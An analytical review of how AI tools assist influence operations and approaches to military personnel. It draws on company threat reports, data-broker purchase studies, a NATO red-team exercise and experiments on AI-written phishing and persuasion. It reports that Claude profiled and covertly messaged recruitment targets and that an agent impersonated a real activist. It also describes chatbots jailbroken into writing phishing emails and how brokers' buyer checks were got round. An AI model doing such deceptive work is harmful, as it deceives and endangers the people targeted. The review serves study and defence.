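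Most of the network's posts on X got few or no likes. Some of its accounts had thousands of followers, but those followers rarely responded to anything, and OpenAI could not tell whether they were real.

Spamouflage, a large network of accounts linked to the Chinese state, used an invented American veteran before Uncle Spam did. In September 2024 the research company Graphika identified a small set of Spamouflage accounts that posed as American voters. According to the Associated Press, one of these personas, "Harlan", at first claimed to be a 29-year-old Army veteran from New York and a Trump supporter. A few months later he claimed to be 31 and from Florida. Most of the accounts drew almost no audience, but one TikTok video under Harlan's name got about 1.5 million views.

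An operator who keeps many personas by hand will make mistakes like the one about Harlan's age. A language model that works from a written file on each persona should make fewer, which removes one of the easier ways to catch a fake.

### Soldiers made for money

People seeking profit have built much bigger followings with fake soldiers than Uncle Spam did. The best known of these soldiers is "Jessica Foster", a blonde woman in Army uniform who first appeared on Instagram at Thanksgiving 2025 and had more than a million followers four months later. A Washington Post investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), found that an AI image generator had probably produced her. The Army had no record of her. Her insignia variously indicated that she was a staff sergeant, a Ranger School graduate or a one-star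 general, and her pictures showed her beside Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi.

The account directed followers to paid sexual content, first on OnlyFans and then on Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI-generated models if it labels them. It isn't clear who ran the account. OnlyFans told the Post that it had removed the OnlyFans account because all creators must be verified human adults. But it told Indicator that the account belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified, which would mean a real woman was involved. Both statements could be true if OnlyFans changed its decision about the account. Meta later confirmed that Instagram had removed the Instagram account, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*.

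One Instagram follower asked Foster, "Why do you NEVER reply?" Her Fanvue profile promised an answer to every message and joked that she was not a robot. Everyone got the same photographs, but followers had to pay for personal attention on Fanvue. The Post did not establish who or what wrote the replies there. Romance scammers used to write such replies by hand, and a chatbot could easily do this work.

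Other accounts use video and a stock script. Tuquero (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly posted AI-generated videos of American soldiers during the Iran war. Many of the soldiers wept, and some addressed their parents, then asked the viewer to follow the account. Together, the 11 accounts had about 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views. That is roughly 143 views per follower, which suggests that most of the audience came from the platforms' recommendations. AI-generated text does little to help an unknown account find an audience, but videos of crying soldiers evidently can help.

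The motive usually appeared to be money. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, linked to a maritime jobs website whose registered telephone number had previously appeared in fraud campaigns. Facebook said that the pages it removed had not been earning money from Facebook's own programs. All of these videos addressed a mass audience instead of being tailored to a particular family.

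The videos may still harm military families. The head of the Military Family Advisory Network, a charity, told Tuquero that families were seeing the videos and questioning what was real, and that they rely on the same platforms for genuine news from the armed forces. Her evidence comes from what families have told her organisation, and it concerns anxiety and distrust more than changed opinions.

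A language model can also help an operator choose whom to deceive. A 22-year-old medical student told Wired that he had used Google's Gemini to develop "Emily Hart", an AI-generated nurse with conservative opinions. Military.com's *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* (2026) reports that Gemini suggested a conservative audience, and older American men in particular, because they tended to spend more and be more loyal. A chatbot's suggestion is weaker evidence than market research, but older Republicans are also the people most likely to trust veterans, according to Gallup, so the same advice would help someone creating a fake soldier persona.

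A Pentagon official told Military.com that impersonating a member of the armed forces breaks federal law. But Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law, told the outlet that the Constitution generally protects a false claim of service made only for fame or influence, and that the claim becomes punishable when used to get money. On Volokh's view, an American who copied Uncle Spam's veterans would face less legal risk than one who copied Jessica Foster.

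Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that accounts like Foster's could become a "bot army" for propaganda, though she did not describe a case where this had happened. Outsiders did take over "Vets for Trump", and an AI-generated soldier's account with a million followers would be easier to take over because there is no real soldier who could disagree or complain.

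### An attempt to recruit people near Uyghur units in Syria

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the clearest published example of a language model helping someone approach individuals for a military purpose. The company calls the operator GTG-14010, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI. The operator worked in Chinese and wanted the kind of information that Chinese state security collects. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor and not an intelligence officer.

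The operator was interested in Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Some Uyghurs in Syria had recently joined Syria's new army, in units that the Chinese government designates as terrorist. The operator used tools unconnected with Claude to extract conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then had Claude organise them into Chinese-language records. Claude also profiled individuals who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic observes that nobody could use those relatives as leverage without the cooperation of China's domestic security services.

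The operator then contacted people in Syria, not necessarily soldiers, who seemed likely to have access to the Uyghur formations. Claude scored them for how approachable they were, and the operator offered some of them payment for reports on the units. During the conversations, which lasted several days, Claude wrote in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they came in and advised the operator throughout. It also played the part of an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Afterwards it wrote up the results in a format that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer. Claude refused to help with some tasks, including covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted the money.

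Most of the method is old, since Chinese recruiters had already used LinkedIn to find Americans with money troubles. Claude supplied the language skills, which let an operator who spoke no Arabic keep up a covert correspondence in a regional dialect. By contrast, the Hamas operatives of 2020 had to make excuses for their poor Hebrew.

The case suggests that AI can help a government even when it wants only a few valuable recruits and can afford to pay someone to write to them, because the right writer may be hard to find. Few people in China can pass for a Syrian who knows military terms. AI probably saves less when the targets are American, since people who write good English are easy to hire, though an operator might still struggle to sound like a Navy machinist's mate.

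Claude also read messages from more than 100 groups, work that would otherwise have taken a team of analysts. Family groups for American military units and veterans' forums contain similar material, including complaints about money, marriages and commanders. Anthropic did not report that this operator looked at any of these.

### Conversations in an activist's name

The other case involves Iranian exiles and people inside Iran. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users, which it calls GTG-84006, to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the users worked for the council's official media. They shared an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent kept long-term notes so it could continue without a person directing each session.

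The operators had the agent clone the personal Telegram account of a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and the operators told it in Persian that it was now that man. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that an AI was involved.

The network also gathered material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological files on dozens of individuals. Anthropic thinks the groupings were probably meant to help tailor messages to different audiences. Some messages were not personalized. The impersonating accounts once sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

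The conversations were tailored by any reasonable definition, since each reply depended on what the other person had just written. The activist's contacts also already knew him, an advantage that an invented persona lacks. A copy of a real veteran who was well known in his unit's online group would have the same advantage, and would probably be more dangerous than even a large number of invented personas like Harlan.

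Anthropic did not determine what effect the conversations had. It also could not tell how much the movement's leaders directed the work, though the operators had an approval committee and often used the phrase "per our contract".

### What GoLaxy built

Anthropic's two cases come from observing people use a product, while the evidence on GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, comes from internal documents leaked to researchers. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues discussed the documents in a 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, whose speakers included two from Vanderbilt University. According to the summary from Lawfare, which publishes the podcast, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas that are hard to get rid of. As described, the system covers nearly every step of personalized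 persuasion, from data to message.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The GoLaxy operations that Lawfare lists concerned the Hong Kong protests of 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and Taiwan's election in January 2024. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects GoLaxy's public platform with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so GoLaxy cannot have used it to write anything for either operation.

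The documents are therefore good evidence that GoLaxy collected personal data on a large scale and worked on real political targets. They are weaker evidence that it had a finished system that used a modern language model to write messages to individuals based on their profiles, because a company that sells to governments has a strong incentive to describe the version it hopes to build.

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that GoLaxy had also collected data on members of Congress and other influential Americans. Some members of Congress are veterans, but GoLaxy was presumably interested in them because of their office. Collecting data on people also does not show that the company sent them messages.

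### A propaganda site before and after AI

None of these cases shows whether AI made an operation better than it would have been without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines this question by comparing what a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it adopted generative AI.

After the site began using AI, it published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment in which people judged articles from both periods. The articles written with AI were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

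AI let the site produce more articles that were neither more nor less convincing than before, which is what an operator with a small staff would want. The before-and-after comparison is limited, however, because the news changed between the two periods and the site's editors may have changed other things as well. The people in the survey also read the articles because the researchers asked them to, so the results don't show whether the higher output attracted new readers or persuaded anyone new.

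Graphika's researchers reached a similar view of output from a wider set of cases. In *Cheap Tricks*, whose subtitle calls the product "AI slop", Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) describe cases that mostly show operations producing more content, faster. Specialists had expected more sophisticated operations when generative AI first became widely available.

### How far the operations reached

AI companies usually describe an influence operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the operation has spread beyond its own accounts. They range from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six, the highest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) rated several operations besides Uncle Spam, and Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. It placed one in Category One,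 three each in Categories Two and Three, and one in Category Four. The table gives a selection.

| Operation | Reported by | Who ran it | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle Spam | OpenAI | China-origin network | 2 | Few or no likes on most posts |
| Sneer Review | OpenAI | Network likely from China | Low 3 at most | 25,000 TikTok likes, some probably fake |
| High Five | OpenAI | Philippine marketing firm | 2 | Most comments got no response |
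| Activist impersonation | Anthropic | Network linked to Iranian exiles | 2 | Mostly the movement's own media |
| Fake local news sites | Anthropic | French advertising agency | 2 | 8,913 articles, little engagement |
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | One operator | 1 | No real audience found |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | One operator | 3 | Several platforms, no wider audience found |
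| Central African radio | Anthropic | Russian-speaking operator | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts |

The two companies seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as activity and engagement on several platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in that category because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. The operation would belong in Category Two under OpenAI's description.

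The engagement counts behind the ratings are also doubtful. In Sneer Review, a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist displayed 199 comments, and OpenAI had seen the operators generate 220. A platform that Anthropic traced to an Istanbul company could produce fake views on request, including a request for a million on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Operators who sell influence have to impress clients as well as the public, and fake popularity may be enough to impress the clients.

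Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions had an established outlet to carry them, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast the material every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two later cases that fit this pattern. A Russian operation ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, and some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented journalists' names, while its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that a Russia-linked group's posts got little reach even though the group had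 used ChatGPT to build a fake institute that listed real experts without their consent.

This suggests that an operator would gain more from reaching veterans through a real veterans' newsletter or a trusted local group than from better prose. The impostor page that Goldsmith found was run without a language model and still outgrew the real organisation's page.

AI companies can report only the operations they catch. They may miss careful operators, and they have no records of those who run an open model, which anyone can download, on private hardware. Early detection also makes the reported reach smaller. Anthropic stopped several operations before they had built an audience, so nobody knows how many people they would have reached.

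This objection is strong for private messages but weaker for mass campaigns, because platforms, journalists and rival governments can see a campaign with a large public audience whichever model wrote it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had run campaigns with AI agents built on open Chinese models. The agents created the fake accounts and wrote the posts with very little human involvement. No AI company could have shut them down, but social media companies and American intelligence noticed them anyway. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to a republished version of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). They did better than Uncle Spam, though officials and security researchers still called the campaigns crude. The companies' choice of cases doesn't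 explain the low reach either, since Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel ones.

The Breakout Scale hardly applies to one-to-one operations, because it measures spread and a recruiter does not want his messages to spread. Anthropic did not rate GTG-14010. It rated GTG-84006 Category Two because of the movement's media and amplifier accounts, and that rating would be the same whether or not the private conversations succeeded.

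Two of Wack's co-authors, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, have since argued that researchers should look for other effects besides changed minds. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, they described tracking 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign had planted about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story had a word that identified it, such as "Cartier," which nobody had been connecting with Zelenskyy before the campaign. In the week after a story appeared, an average of 8 percent of posts on X about Zelenskyy were about that story.

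That is a large share, though a count of words includes posts that called the Cartier story ridiculous. The campaign also depended on paid influencers, so the figure does not measure what AI contributed. Linvill suggested that propaganda can work on policymakers who mistake online talk for public opinion, and his reasoning also applies to fake veterans. A legislator who wanted to know how veterans felt about a bill might be misled by posts from "Veterans for Justice", even if the posts had not persuaded any veterans.

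It is unclear whether these operations change opinions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence the public. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that AI now out-persuades human experts in controlled studies, but argues that there is no evidence of the same power in real-world use. He is right about the lack of evidence, but hardly anyone has been in a position to produce it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a comparison group of people who did not see the material, and a Breakout rating does not measure how many readers changed their minds.

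Evidence of private approaches to service members has usually come from prosecutors, long after the first contact. A Chinese officer first wrote to Jinchao Wei in February 2022, and the public learned of it when the Justice Department charged Wei in August 2023. If someone used a language model to write a similar message to an American sailor in the summer of 2026, and the case took as long, the public would learn of it around the beginning of 2028.

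## Tests of how soldiers' personal data can be used against them

Researchers can play the adversary themselves to learn how an approach to soldiers might go, instead of waiting years for a prosecution. They have bought military records from data brokers, tracked phones around bases and, in one case, contacted soldiers during an exercise and influenced what some of them did. These tests leave little doubt that a stranger can get the data, but there is much less evidence about what a stranger can do with it. Most of that evidence comes from a 2018 test whose organisers kept the most important details secret, and from experiments in which civilians received phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a link or giving up information.

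### Buying the records

*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long Duke University project funded by the US Military Academy at West Point. The team first searched the websites of 533 data brokers and found the word "military" 7,728 times and "veteran" 6,776 times. The lists for sale included one of veterans who own a motorcycle and one called "Hard Core Military Families". One broker offered data on 18 million "verified" veterans, roughly the number alive in the country at the time.

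The team then contacted 12 brokers and bought from three of them. It bought five files using an American web address, then three more from the same three brokers using a .asia address and an internet connection in Singapore. In total it paid a little over $10,000 for about 50,000 records, all of which named a person.

| Buyer's web address | People in the file | Price per record | Details beyond name and contact information |
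|---|---|---|---|
| American | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.20 | Branch or agency |
| American | 5,000 relatives and friends of personnel | $0.20 | None |
| American | 15,000 military personnel | $0.22 | 15 health conditions |
| American | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.125 | None |
| American | 4,951 active-duty personnel around Washington | $0.21 | Politics, religion, income, credit rating, whether they had children |
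| .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans around Washington | $0.32 | None |
| .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans | $0.12 | Marital status, home value, interest in politics and gambling |
| .asia | 5,048 personnel and veterans around Washington and certain bases | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, religion, ethnicity, children's ages and sexes |

Larger orders would have cost much less per record. One broker's price fell from 20 cents a record for an order of 2,500 people to one cent for 1.5 million or more. The same broker claimed to have email addresses for 4.25 million veterans. If that was true, someone could have bought basic contact details for about a quarter of American veterans for roughly $43,000.

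The brokers' checks on the buyer were inconsistent, and some seemed meant more to secure payment than to identify the buyer. One broker wanted to verify the team's identity by phone but said the team could skip the call by paying with a wire transfer, which it did. Another asked to see the material the team planned to mail out, but dropped the request when the team said it would not contact anyone. A sales representative who dealt with the .asia address complained of being unable to vet the company. The representative withheld income and credit data but sold the team everything else it had asked for, and later asked why it did not buy 100,000 records at once.

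Two brokers objected that the buyer had no website or was not a verified company, and a third said it did not sell location data around military sites. But a buyer turned away by one broker can try another. One of the three sellers had an internal rule against selling health data on the armed forces, while another sold the team 15,000 health records.

The purchases from "Asia" were a weaker test of foreign access than they sound, because Duke's postal address was on the wire forms and an attentive broker could have worked out that the money came from an American university. A payment from a bank in Shanghai might have met more resistance. But Justin Sherman, who led the project, told The Record that the study was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign state could do, since Russian intelligence agencies are not barred from deception and could set up shell companies. He is probably right, because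 a shell company with a decent website would have answered most of the brokers' objections. A federal rule issued in 2025 puts restrictions on selling some of this data to certain countries, but an intermediary elsewhere could still buy it.

The accuracy of the records is less clear. In the file of active-duty personnel around Washington, 51 percent were women and 72 percent were Republicans, but about 17 percent of all service members are women and about 34 percent identify as Republican. Another broker's "active-duty" file included people at the Transportation Security Administration, a civilian agency. In the health file, 11 people supposedly had Alzheimer's disease and one had all 15 of the listed conditions. In some records, the number of children did not match the children described in the same row. The team did not contact anyone in the files, so it could not check the entries with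 them.

Mistakes like these matter more in tailored persuasion than in ordinary advertising. A company loses only the postage when it mails a coupon to the wrong person, but a stranger who claims to have served with a man and asks about his two sons will expose the lie if the man has one daughter. An operator can avoid this by checking the purchased record against the person's own posts, but doing so takes time for each target.

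### What investigators found online

For *Information Environment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had its criminal investigators search for defense information on the open web, on sites that require a login, and on the dark web, which requires special software to access. One military press release named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training. Using an identifier in that release, the investigators found the person's date of birth and photographs of family members. They also found online support groups where relatives of deployed sailors shared the sailors' photographs and messages, and a private group where an aircraft carrier's public affairs staff announced promotions with ranks and pictures.

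The armed forces and their families had published much of this themselves, for good reasons. Families want to celebrate promotions, and support groups only work if members can talk about their lives. A data broker is unlikely to have these facts. An operator could learn a sailor's credit rating from a broker's record, but not that her ship docked for the holidays and her mother came to see her.

GAO wrote four fictional scenarios based on the findings. In one, an adversary uses details about a service member's family to win a child's trust and possibly abduct the child. Pentagon security officials called the scenarios realistic and plausible, and said they had seen people target relatives during deployments. GAO gives no details of those cases, and the officials' opinion does not show that any of the scenarios has happened. GAO also warned that artificial intelligence makes it faster to combine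 scattered pieces of data into a profile, but it did not measure how much faster. GAO relied on the Duke team for the price of records, so the two studies are not independent evidence about price.

The review is more informative about soldiers' training. GAO asked ten military organisations for their training material. Of the 24 documents that dealt with the problem, 19 treated it as operations security, which means keeping plans and capabilities secret. None came from training on insider threats, which covers people who betray their own organisation, sometimes at a foreign agent's request. A soldier could therefore learn not to post a ship's position without learning how a stranger might use his divorce to befriend him. As of May 2026, GAO still listed all 12 of its recommendations as open.

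### Phones on bases

Phones reveal information their owners never chose to post. Each phone has an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different apps. Apps can record this code along with the phone's location and pass both to data brokers. The code doesn't include a name, but where a phone is at night is usually its owner's home.

In April 2019 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter showed how easily location data can be used to identify people. *Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020) describes how the newspaper's journalists bought location data and looked for phones that were regularly at the Swedish Security Police, the armed forces or the signals intelligence agency during the day. They then traced those phones to their owners' homes. Some of the people they identified told the newspaper they had not known that apps were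 collecting and selling their data.

A larger investigation covered American forces in Germany. According to Heise's *Media research*, journalists from Netzpolitik, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Wired used 3.6 billion location points that an American data broker gave them for free. In *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking US Soldiers and Spies*, they reported tracking up to 12,313 devices that seemed to have been in or around at least 11 military and intelligence sites. Up to 189 of the devices sent a total of 38,474 location signals from inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. Some of the devices may have belonged to contractors or visitors, so these are not counts of soldiers.

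Nobody has fully explained where the data came from. According to Wired, a Florida broker said the Lithuanian company Eskimi had supplied it, but Eskimi denied that role. Lawfare pointed out that the journalists had obtained all of the data legally, including data on service members' children and on people who visited brothels.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a letter of April 14, 2026 that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. Satter (2026) reported in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that the letter gave no further details and that members of Congress had tried and failed to get more. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*, the services have since said that they disabled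 the advertising ID on many of their devices, but a privacy specialist told Reuters that apps could still track people in more complicated ways.

The most obvious use of location data is aiming missiles and drones. Someone who wants to influence a soldier could also use it to find a secret to threaten him with, or to learn something harmless, like which gym he goes to on Thursdays, that would help a stranger seem familiar. The journalists in Germany and Sweden tested whether they could find people, but did not test whether they could influence them.

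### The NATO centre's test on soldiers

*The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes a 2018 test by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. A team from the centre joined the red team, the group that plays the enemy, in a military exercise in an unnamed allied country. The centre's team wanted to know how much it could learn about the soldiers taking part, and whether it could use this information to get them to leave their positions or neglect their duties.

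The researchers spent three to four weeks planning the operation, setting up accounts, studying what people were saying online and drafting messages. To attract the people they wanted to study, they made Facebook pages, known as honeypot pages, that republished news about the exercise. They also made impostor pages that copied the armed forces' official page, four profiles that impersonated real service members, and one profile of an invented person.

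The researchers used Facebook advertisements to bring soldiers to the pages, which promoted closed groups. Inside the groups, the fake accounts asked soldiers about their battalions and work, according to *Attacking Soldiers on Social Media* (Schneier, 2019). The researchers then looked up group members on other platforms and in public databases, sent friend requests and wrote to some of them directly.

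Once the researchers had found one member of a unit, Facebook's "suggested friends" feature led them to the others, much as LinkedIn's suggestions had helped Jun Wei Yeo find people for his Chinese handlers. One of Facebook's search tools also listed people by employer, even if they had hidden where they worked. Twitter was no help, but Instagram had the most up-to-date information because soldiers used it during the exercise.

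The team identified every member of certain units, found the exact locations of several battalions and learned about troop movements. It located exercise participants to within about a kilometre, including soldiers in units essential to the mission. Soldiers told the researchers more in conversation than they had posted publicly. The team obtained phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from all the participants it targeted this way.

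Bay and Biteniece also write that what they had learned let them "instil undesirable behaviour" during the exercise. This is the report's most important claim, but they don't describe the behaviour, say how many soldiers took part in it or quote any of the messages.

### How long the fake accounts lasted

Bay and Biteniece are more open about what happened to their pages and profiles, which were also a test of Facebook's defences.

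| What the team created | How long it lasted | Reason it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot pages | 2 weeks | Reports to Facebook |
| Impostor pages copying the official page | 1 to 2 hours | Breach of Facebook's terms |
| Closed groups | Never suspended | |
| Profile of an invented person | Never suspended | |
| Profiles copying four real people | Two lasted 2 hours, one lasted a day, one was never suspended | Reports to Facebook and suspicious activity that it detected |

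When Facebook closed the honeypot pages, the team could no longer advertise to the followers it had paid to attract. The armed forces had reported several of the fakes, and someone once circulated a warning about a page, but the operation still worked.

Three of the four profiles that copied real people lasted a day or less, while the profile of an invented person survived. A copied identity may be more convincing to the real person's friends, but they or the real person can also notice the copy. Five profiles are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that an operator who copies a well-known veteran gains trust and also runs a higher risk of discovery. The closed groups may have survived because outsiders could not see into them.

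### What the test leaves out

The team had no comparison group of soldiers whom it left alone. Soldiers sometimes neglect their duties without an enemy's influence, so a reader can't tell how much of the undesirable behaviour would have happened anyway. This matters less for some behaviours than others. If a soldier walked to a particular crossroads after receiving a message asking him to go there, the cause would be obvious without a comparison group, but it wouldn't be if he was just slow to report for duty. Bay and Biteniece say that operational security prevents them from disclosing their exact methods or how well those methods worked.

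That also means there is no success rate. The team may have influenced five of the ten soldiers it wrote to, or five of 500. It followed privacy rules and stored no personal data from the experiment, so nobody can use such data to work out the rate now. Soldiers might also respond differently in war, when leaving a post under fire risks their own and other people's lives rather than a reprimand. They might be more suspicious of a strange message, or so frightened that they were less careful.

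*NATO Troops Were Located, Tricked Into Disobeying Orders in Research Experiment* (2019), relying on Wired's account, reported that the researchers had identified 150 soldiers, spent only $60, and even persuaded service members to leave their posts. The published report makes none of these claims. It refers to "a significant amount of people", gives no cost, and mentions soldiers leaving their positions only as an example of what the team hoped to achieve. Bay and colleagues' later paper calls the cost "very low". The press figures may well have come from the researchers, but 150 is the number of soldiers the team identified, not the number it influenced. The $60 can hardly include wages, since even one researcher's pay for three or four weeks would be many times that.

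Bay and colleagues mention two other tests. In 2018 students at Tallinn Technical University identified and located allied ships and sailors during an exercise, and in 2016 a red team got members of the public to help locate military units quickly enough for an enemy to fire on them. As described, both tests were about finding forces. The 2018 test from Riga is therefore the main evidence that someone can use a soldier's personal data to change what he does. It is good evidence that this can be done, but it gives almost no indication of how often it would work.

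### Phishing emails written by language models

Phishing experiments do have success rates, and some have comparison groups. They also come closer to testing AI than the Riga research does, because the researchers in Riga wrote to soldiers years before ChatGPT existed.

In 2023 a team that included the security researcher Fred Heiding sent phishing emails to 112 volunteers. Emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got clicks from 30 to 44 percent of recipients. Emails that people designed by hand, using a set of rules about what makes a deception convincing, got clicks from 69 to 79 percent.

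The gap had apparently closed by the following year. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, from late 2024, Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested a tool that automatically searched the web for information about a person, compiled a profile and wrote an email to fit it. The study divided 101 participants among four kinds of message.

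| Message | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Email by human experts | 54% |
| Email researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI email with a person's corrections | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants and wrong for 4 percent. That compares well with some of the files the Duke team bought, though the two studies measured accuracy differently.

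The identical 54 percent figures do not prove that the AI was as good as the experts. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is roughly 28 percentage points, so the experts could have been much better or much worse than the AI. The 42-point lead over the control emails is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the control emails were arbitrary phishing messages. A fairer comparison would have been an equally well-written email from the same model that used no information about the recipient.

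In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen got several commercial chatbots to write phishing emails despite their safety rules, and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers. About 11 percent fell for them. That is far below the 54 percent in the earlier study, but the two studies also used different emails and found their volunteers differently, so the gap does not show that older people are harder to fool. No group received emails written by people, so the study also does not show whether AI made the emails more effective.

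Neither study specifically tested soldiers or veterans, though some of the older volunteers may have served. The 2024 models are also several generations old. Newer ones can presumably write phishing emails at least as well, but where more than half of recipients already click, better writing has limited room to increase that share.

### What a click shows

A click shows that the recipient briefly found the message believable, or interesting enough to look into. How much that matters depends on what the operator wants. If the link installs spyware or opens a fake login page, a click may be most of what the operator needs. The Hamas operatives who courted Israeli soldiers needed them to do little more than install an app.

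A click or a reply is only the first step in recruiting someone to pass on secrets. The recruitment of the Army analyst Korbein Schultz took months. A message that gets 54 percent of people to click might get far fewer to write a report for pay, and hardly any to hand over a classified one.

Phishing experiments measure persuasion only in the narrow sense of whether people clicked a link, which shows very little about political persuasion. Someone may open a link about cuts to veterans' benefits and finish the article with the same opinion he started with. The emails also succeed by hiding their purpose, so a person who clicks on a fake conference invitation has been misled about who sent it without changing his mind about anything.

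The NATO centre's team in Riga tried to get soldiers to leave their posts, a more demanding result than the phishing studies sought, because leaving a post can have consequences. The team reported that soldiers did leave but did not measure this, whereas the phishing studies measured a smaller act precisely.

### The work a model can take over

The Riga team spent most of its effort on each soldier going through his accounts, identifying his unit, deciding what might persuade him, writing to him and keeping the conversation going. In 2024, Heiding's tool automated the research and the first message. In 2026, the Chinese-speaking operator whom Anthropic caught approaching people in Syria used Claude for the profiling, the messages and much of the conversation.

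As a rough calculation, suppose the reading and writing take one hour per soldier. One person would need nearly four weeks to cover the 150 soldiers in the press reports, which a small team could manage, but about 25 years to cover the 50,000 people in Duke's files. At $20 an hour, the labour for Duke's files would cost $1 million, roughly a hundred times the price of the records. Soldiers' personal data was therefore already cheap in 2023, and most of the expense was the labour needed to use it. A language model removes most of that expense, and Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

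A model can also correct a broker's record by comparing it with the soldier's public posts and removing errors, such as two listed sons who do not exist. Few operators would have bothered to do this by hand for thousands of people.

A language model is less help in keeping Facebook from shutting down pages, which is how the Riga team lost most of its own. An operator who writes to 50,000 soldiers needs many more than five accounts, and any of those soldiers could report them. A more patient operator might have a model play several members of a closed group, since Facebook never suspended the team's groups. But the soldiers had come to those groups through pages and advertisements, and Facebook shut the pages down within two weeks.

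## Experiments on how far a conversation with AI changes opinions

Clicks do not measure changes of opinion, so researchers who study political persuasion ask people what they think. In these experiments, a ten- or fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot often shifts opinions more than a skilled human can, though most of the shift disappears within months. In the one long experiment where people chose what to discuss, arguments that a chatbot slipped into the conversation had almost no effect.

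### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for letting veterans see private doctors at public expense. They recruit 2,000 people and ask each to rate the idea from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the idea. The other half, the control group, spend the same time talking to a chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates the idea again.

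Suppose the first group's average goes from 50 to 61 and the control group's from 50 to 52. The persuasion effect is (61 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 9 points. The researchers subtract the control group's two-point rise because it happened without any argument, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including what they saw on the news that week. The first rating isn't necessary, but it makes the estimate much more precise, because people differ from one another far more than a conversation changes them. Weeks or months later, the researchers can ask both groups again to see how much of the nine-point effect remains.

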